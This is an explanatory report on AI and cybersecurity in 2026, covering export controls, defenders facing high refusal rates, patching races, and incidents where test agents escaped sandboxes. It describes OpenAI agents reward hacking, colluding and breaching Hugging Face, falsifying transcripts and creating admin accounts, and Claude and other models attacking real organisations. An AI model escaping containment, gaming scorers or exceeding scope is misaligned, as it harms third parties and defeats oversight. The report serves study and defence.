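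The order was poorly matched to the danger because nationality is a weak guide to who will misuse a model. It cut off foreign defenders along with foreign spies, and American defenders lost Mythos 5 as well. Fortune (2026) reports that a second Commerce letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers got it back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with the company.

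Anthropic had by then trained the stricter classifier that blocks the technique. As a result of the dispute, Fable 5 became less helpful with routine debugging, even though the requests that led to the change were close to what a defender would ask.

The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work, but fairly high on ease of use, because it needed little more than a request to fix some code. The draft doesn't yet include a way to combine such different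 scores, which a government would need when deciding whether to act.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A developer with such checks could have kept serving Americans in June, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people who only want help with homework or email.

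### When defenders get refused

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Guardrails on American models blocked Hugging Face's incident responders, so they turned to a Chinese model. Incident response is especially likely to trigger safeguards because responders have to handle the attacker's code and commands, and asking a model what malware does can look a lot like asking how to improve it.

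Other defenders shared Hugging Face's problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Daybreak Blue now covers incident response and malware analysis, so it should reduce the problem for members. But OpenAI reviews each application and doesn't approve all of them, so the programme is of little use to a company that first hears of it during a break-in. Developers could offer emergency access, though attackers would then have a reason to fake emergencies.

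Restricted access also favours large organisations. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software may have to work with a weaker tool than a bank's security department. A small hospital may have nobody able to fill in the application or use the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which helps with costs but not with a lack of staff.

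The best reply to this objection is that many small organisations benefit indirectly. If Mozilla uses a restricted model to fix Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving access to a few dozen well-chosen software makers could therefore protect a very large number of users. However, fixing shared software does not help a hospital whose own staff left a database open to the internet, which is the kind of mistake that ShinyHunters affiliates looked for.

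The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This objection is weaker the further those models lag behind frontier models.

If leading Chinese open-weight models trail GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July, then by the end of November defenders with only Daybreak Blue had spent almost three of those months without Astra's full abilities. Attackers didn't have those abilities either, so the restrictions hadn't put Blue members behind. But if OpenAI waits much longer to give Blue members the full abilities, they will get no head start on attackers, and only organisations with Red will have benefited from one.

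### Can defenders patch in time?

Staged release is supposed to let defenders fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Models now find flaws quickly enough for this. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. In tests on the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

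Reports differ on whether all the vulnerabilities have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the software's owners have patched all of them. But ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had given the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, that work on other fixes was continuing, and that Mozilla had begun to include the Firefox fixes. ETV Bharat's account is more specific and seems more likely, since maintainers have to check that each patch works without breaking something else.

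If all 948 exploitable flaws still needed fixing, the maintainers would have to review and release about 55 fixes a week to finish within four months, or about 31 a week to finish within seven. AI can write the patches, and OpenAI supplies them with its reports, but someone trustworthy still has to approve code that will run on a large share of the world's servers. An attacker who could slip one malicious patch in among these fixes would have an easier way in than hunting for flaws.

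Cost is not a great barrier to either side. According to TechCrunch, the Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. The total is only slightly more than the $1 million budget that RAND attributes to a criminal syndicate. A syndicate may also need only one or two good exploits, whereas defenders have to fix every flaw that an attacker might find.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a patch comes out. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed. Anthropic says opportunistic criminals already race to exploit newly patched flaws before users install the fix. A model that speeds up this work gives users less time to update. A wave of several hundred patches could put people who are slow to update at greater risk for a while, because each patch would give attackers another flaw to study.

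The months gained therefore most help people whose software updates itself. Someone using Firefox may get a fix within days without doing anything. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment, and can't switch the equipment off whenever it likes. If the maker of an old router has stopped issuing updates, seven months of warning won't help the owner unless they replace the router.

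## When models under test break into outside systems

Tests that measure a model's hacking skill have led to real break-ins. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers turn off the classifiers that normally block attacks, give the model hacking tools and tell it to break into a target. A sandbox is meant to keep the attack away from real systems, but it is software too, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in it. The risk is greatest with a new model, because nobody yet knows what it can do.

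Models keep their safety training when the classifiers are turned off, and testers had been relying partly on that training to keep models to their assigned tasks. In 2026, models went beyond those tasks in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

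The behaviour began in May, during training. Some tasks needed files that the agents couldn't reach, which was OpenAI's mistake. Agents started leaving one another notes in a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym agents. Responders investigated, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

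Agents got out again the next day. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed online, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had also copied private data and four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

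Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents interfering with its own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials because of its own break-in, and that is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. It learned this on 20 July, nine days after the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

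OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for. It had also let testing continue or resume after alarms in June and early July, and an earlier alarm helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop the test.

### What the agents were after

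OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. It says the agents went looking for the answers online. According to METR, however, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags that prove success, but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them by the intended route. By METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

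METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. This counts against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating.

METR's explanation of the motive is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But METR had only three people at OpenAI for six days. They concentrated on a single week of activity and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company cut nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

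How to prevent these break-ins depends on the agent's motive. Hiding the answers might be enough to discourage an agent that is only trying to copy them, but an agent that is trying to deceive its examiner might also falsify the record of what it did. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. If so, investigators should rely on those logs more than on an agent's own transcript.

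The tasks themselves made cheating more likely. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests built with Irregular. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines and left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

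In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, recognised that it was real and continued in all four runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code registry, where 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

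The victims hadn't noticed the break-ins. The earliest of the first three took place in April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Google and Meta have also reported cases of agents going rogue, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

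In July, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic argued that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that conclusion and called the behaviour misaligned.

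Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to say that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

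The fact that the internal model stopped also looks less reassuring now. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic's September conclusion deserves more trust than its July one because it is based on experiments and makes the company's models look worse. But Anthropic is still judging its own product. It has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

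### AISI's open-internet test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

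| Case | State of the sandbox | What the models did | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents broke out | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together | Stolen credentials, code and private data | Hugging Face saw the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | Single agents attacked real organisations | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records | Anthropic, in old transcripts |
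| AISI | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found | AISI's security team |

### A failure of security or of alignment?

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment failures and security failures require different remedies.

If these incidents were security failures, the remedy is better containment. Testers should close every route to the internet, including indirect ones through shared services, and give each agent only the credentials it needs. They should also monitor tests live and be able to stop them immediately. These measures would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Willison called AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the internet open and switched the classifiers off.

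Strict containment makes a test less realistic, though. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model without internet access may seem weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. AISI had judged open access worth the risk, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

The security explanation is also incomplete because it doesn't account for differences between models. Every model in AISI's test had the same open connection, yet Mythos 5 misused it in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never misused it in a combined 44 runs. The weaker models may have lacked the skill. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

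If these were alignment failures, the remedy is a model that stays within its authorised scope and stops when it can't finish the task honestly. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded the opposite. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably because the agent pursues a wish without the limits that the person making it took for granted.

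There is some evidence that developers can reduce this behavior. In November, Anthropic published a test called Siren, which gives models routine maintenance work in deliberately weak sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Anthropic's newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. However, Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, more often than the older ones. Anthropic doesn't know whether the newest models were careful because they were better trained or because they suspected a test.

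The alignment explanation is also incomplete, because the testers often hadn't said what the authorised scope was. Anthropic's prompts didn't list which systems the model could attack, and AISI hadn't told agents to leave real people alone. A model instructed to attack something needs to know where to stop. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its rules to Siren, the newest models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, compared with 21–32% before. Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Clear rules take little effort to write and testers should always give them, but they won't restrain every model. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew it was out of scope.

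Even a model that rarely misbehaves would be risky at this scale. If 20,000 agents each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaving their assigned scope, about 20 would do so. One of them could then tell the other agents how, as happened at OpenAI, and the failure would become common.

A misaligned model makes its own sandbox less reliable, so the risk is higher than the product of the sandbox's and the model's separate failure rates. Suppose that 1% of test runs have a gap in the sandbox, and that a model is willing to use such a gap in 1% of runs. If the two are independent, one run in 10,000 goes wrong, or about 14 in a set as large as the one Anthropic first searched. They probably were independent in Anthropic's incidents, because a person had left the connection open. They weren't at OpenAI, because the agents went looking for gaps.

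Security should come before alignment for now, because testers can check before a test whether a connection is closed, but they have no comparable check on how a model will behave in a situation nobody thought to try. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this serious. But OpenAI's agents got through a closed sandbox, so developers can't put off work on alignment until containment is finished.

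### The model as an insider

Security teams can act without settling which explanation is right, by treating these agents as insider threats.

The agents' activity inside OpenAI shows why this is useful. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. They then set up connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. An agent that isn't trying to steal model weights could still make it easier for someone else to steal them. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created, much as they would after firing a dishonest system administrator.

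AISI says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic similarly tells customers who run its agents, in its documentation, that a model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Anthropic advises them to limit an agent's network access to the destinations it needs and to review those permissions regularly.

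The comparison with an employee has limits. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can deter most employees, but it presumably has little effect on an agent that exists for one test. Few employees could recruit hundreds of colleagues in three days. If one copy of a model misbehaves, the others may well do the same because they share its weights.

Investigators can often read a model's reasoning as it works, and they can restart the model from the moment before a break-in as many times as they like. However, when Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old incidents, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, which the company considers the most worrying of the four. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this type of behaviour.

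## How security work is organised inside AI developers

The people who received the June 2026 alarm about OpenAI's agents let the test continue. How a developer responds to such a warning depends on how it divides its security work and who has the power to stop other people's work.

### Five jobs

Developers draw their organisation charts differently, but each of them needs people to do five jobs.

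| Job | Main concern | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate and infrastructure security | Outsiders breaking in | Login rules, isolated networks, repaired flaws |
| Insider-risk work | Staff or AI agents misusing their access | Vetting, alerts, investigations |
| Threat intelligence | Customers misusing models | Banned accounts, reports on attackers |
| Safeguards engineering | Harmful requests and answers | Classifiers, schemes for trusted users |
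| Red teams for models | Unknown abilities, weak safeguards | Capability tests, reports of jailbreaks |

*Team Pillars*, a recruiting guide, describes Anthropic's security teams in unusual detail, but it isn't on Anthropic's website, so its authorship is uncertain. According to the guide, a team called Identity and Secrets controls which people and AI agents can access the model weights. Infrastructure Security controls the traffic that leaves the network. A team called i3 (incidents, investigations and intelligence) responds to outside attacks and insider threats.

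If a thief used a researcher's login to copy model weights, the first team would have issued the login, the second would control the traffic, and the third, i3, would have to investigate. Each might notice only a small oddity. The guide assigns a fourth team to collect everyone's logs in one place, which is probably the best protection against missing the theft.

Teams outside security handle safeguards and model testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions a Frontier Red Team, which publishes research on emerging risks, and a Safeguards team, which tests models with outside experts. Safeguards work is closer to machine learning than to network security. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a hiring post, required a strong machine-learning background but not experience in safety.

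OpenAI has separate safety, security and research teams. Google DeepMind can rely on its parent company, whose security staff protect the data centres and whose Threat Intelligence Group reports on hackers' misuse of Gemini. The published accounts don't give each team's size or budget, so outsiders can't tell whether a team is well staffed or exists only in name.

### Who can say no

At OpenAI, a panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release.

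At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the final decision. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The two executives need approval from both bodies only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. This exception is well chosen because a company under competitive pressure would find that argument especially convenient.

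Google DeepMind's framework named several internal councils in its February 2025 version, including one for AGI safety, that could review plans for dangerous models.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who are also responsible for revenue normally make the final decisions, but objections from their staff can still matter. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

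OpenAI has changed how it decides to stop an experiment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together. They have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

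Under this rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. A shutdown within an hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. The shutdown itself should be quick. OpenAI published its current safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the hour will therefore go to people deciding whether to give that order.

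### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra shows how these teams depend on one another.

Security engineers decide what the training machines can connect to. OpenAI now isolates any job that runs code a model has written, so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that during Astra's development, OpenAI also began strengthening the encryption of model weights and tightening limits on access to networks and tools.

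On 7 August, after preliminary tests, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused all work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra before release.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning.

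For the release, safeguards engineers had to make the public version of the model refuse advanced cyber requests, while another group vetted the few customers who got its full cyber abilities. Since the release, investigators have been looking for misuse that the filters miss.

When a security incident occurs, responders contain it first and executives review it later. In *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI promised that both the advisory group and the board committee would review that incident.

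Testers can find out how dangerous a model is only after training has produced weights that could be stolen. OpenAI was still strengthening its defences when it learned what Astra might be able to do, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs remained paused because they hadn't moved to the safer systems. A spy who broke in that summer could have stolen the model before it was rated. Developers therefore need to base their security on what they expect the next model to be able to do, with some margin.

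### What the frameworks promise

Under all three companies' safety frameworks, a model should get more protection the more harm a stolen copy could do. The frameworks differ on which abilities matter and how much protection each requires.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model good at cyberattacks** | No threshold of its own | "High" security controls; at Critical, halt development until standards exist | About SL2 |
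| **Model that can automate AI research** | Research on new defences and close monitoring; SL4 recommended for the whole industry | Halt development until standards exist | About SL4 |
| **If rivals do less** | Doesn't promise to follow its industry recommendations alone | May adjust its requirements | Adoption may depend on others |

A model that excels at hacking but can't do research would thus face different security rules at each company. OpenAI has the strictest wording for such a model, but it can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself, and its framework gives only illustrative examples of security controls. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical models. When Astra came close to that level 16 months later, the company was still raising its security standards as it went.

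The RAND levels in the Google DeepMind column are easier for outsiders to judge, because each level is defined by the attackers the developer should be able to stop. But SL2 doesn't cover criminal gangs or insiders, so it seems low for a model that could be very useful to a gang.

### How the promises weakened

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who stole weights to sell them.

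Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a larger change. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safety and security measures. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it now promises to delay its own until it has made a strong safety case, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. That condition would probably never hold in a close race, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often a few months apart.

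Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite noted that the company could always revise it, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it was more binding. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, agreed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about limits was better than promises a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

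OpenAI already had a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since April 2025 the company has been able to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't rise. If each company may relax its requirements when another does, one poorly protected release could lower the standard for all of them.

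In place of its earlier, firmer promise, Anthropic now publishes dated goals and regular risk reports. Outsiders can easily check whether the company meets these goals, but the company can also easily change the dates. In May it postponed the first phase of its work on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same people to fix ordinary weaknesses first. This was a sensible reason, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic published it.

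### What stopped in 2026

| When | Company | What it paused or moved | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved; most new features paused | Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training tasks frozen for about a month | Faulty tasks were rewarding cheating |
| July–August | Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier training tasks | Its models had broken into real systems |
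| July–August | OpenAI | Training on deployment models for two weeks; its largest planned run | Hugging Face and Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Start of the next model's training moved to January | A higher safety standard |

Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff began before the summer's break-ins, so it was not a response to them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work in a programme that began in early April, while some researchers moved to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. During the programme, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

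That effort missed the part of the company's work that failed in July. Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests finished, and it gave outside contractors' tests the least attention. Its new monitors watch tests live, and they end the test and alert a person when a model tries to escape.

The November delay wasn't a response to a break-in either. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number could reflect a very thorough search or very weak security, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how serious the flaws were.

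#### The price in speed

Monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run them. OpenAI acknowledged that its stronger isolation rules had caused great cost and delay to frontier research. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, says that researchers can't proceed with a job until it meets the requirements, however long that takes.

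A delay also reduces a company's lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a Chinese developer kept working at full speed, a six-week stop would use up between 12% and 23% of that gap. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Better security could also save the entire lead if it prevents a theft.

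Speed can also weaken security unintentionally. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its training mix.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its priorities than its policy is, because the policy probably didn't require the delay. It is harder to know whether the company will do the same next time, because it now has many more shareholders who lose money when a product is late. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay.

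### Watching the staff

A developer vets people before giving them access and monitors them afterwards. In 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for doing both. Employees would have different clearance levels. All access to the model weights would be temporary and would require a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait and sweep its offices for listening devices.

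Vetting is the harder part for a private company. Gekker and colleagues say that vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities requires governments and companies to work together. But government checks would narrow the choice of staff, because US security clearances are normally only for citizens.

Anthropic's safeguards against its own misconduct also make secrets harder to keep. The company gives its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, so that somebody can object if the public version is misleading. It gives its unredacted security goals to every full-time employee. A spy on the staff could read these documents too. Sharing the risk reports is probably worth that danger, but sharing the security goals so widely is harder to justify because they show which defences are unfinished.

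Monitoring can also discourage whistleblowers. Anthropic wants AI to be searching central records of its development work by January 2027, looking for worrying behaviour by people and AI agents. An employee who gathers documents to show that the company broke its safety policy may look much like one preparing to steal them. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, but this does little to protect them if the monitoring reveals who opened the files.

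### Outside help

Contractors bring skills that a developer lacks, but they often work for several developers at once, so one contractor's mistake can affect them all. KTVU reports that when Meta's Muse model broke into another company, Meta blamed a misconfiguration in tests by the contractor Irregular. Irregular had also helped build the tests in which Claude models attacked real organisations.

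Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access from the test environment by default, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Testers should also make sure that the task is solvable, since impossible tasks make models more likely to cheat. In prompts, they should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, and a model that has been told it is offline may mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

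Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, but AI may soon do much of this work. Anthropic compared an automated red team with human bounty hunters on eight questions, each tested against three versions of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The automated system matched the best human attack in one of the 24 cases and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. The test covered only those classifiers, so it doesn't show that a company can stop paying people to look for ways into its network. Outsiders can also publish a flaw that a company would rather ignore, which an internal tool can't do.

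Governments test safeguards as well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two governments' testing teams with material improvements to the company's systems. Intelligence about foreign operations is harder to share. If only cleared employees can read a warning, they may not be able to tell the engineers who have to change the network why the change is urgent.

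Developers can warn one another without such restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives them a place to do so, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Events over the summer support their view. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Google's models broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

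### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the models and the hardware they run on. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since stealing it would add little danger.

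California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering by outsiders or their own staff. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how strong the security must be, so a developer could comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out.

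SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the rule wouldn't require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model if nobody had yet been harmed.

### The argument over compulsory standards

The best argument for compulsory standards is that a developer doesn't bear the whole cost of a theft. Suppose that losing a model would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $300 million security programme would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. On average, the programme would save the developer $250 million, which is less than it costs, but it would save society as a whole $1.25 billion. A company that cares only about its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, even if it understands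 the danger perfectly.

A rule would also ease the race between American companies and prevent them from dropping a promise just because it had become inconvenient. Amodei wants Congress to go further than security standards. He has proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, licensed outside testers, evaluators with employee-level access, and regulators who can block a model's training or release. UA.News reports that he also proposed a legal pause of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses new advanced models to improve future ones.

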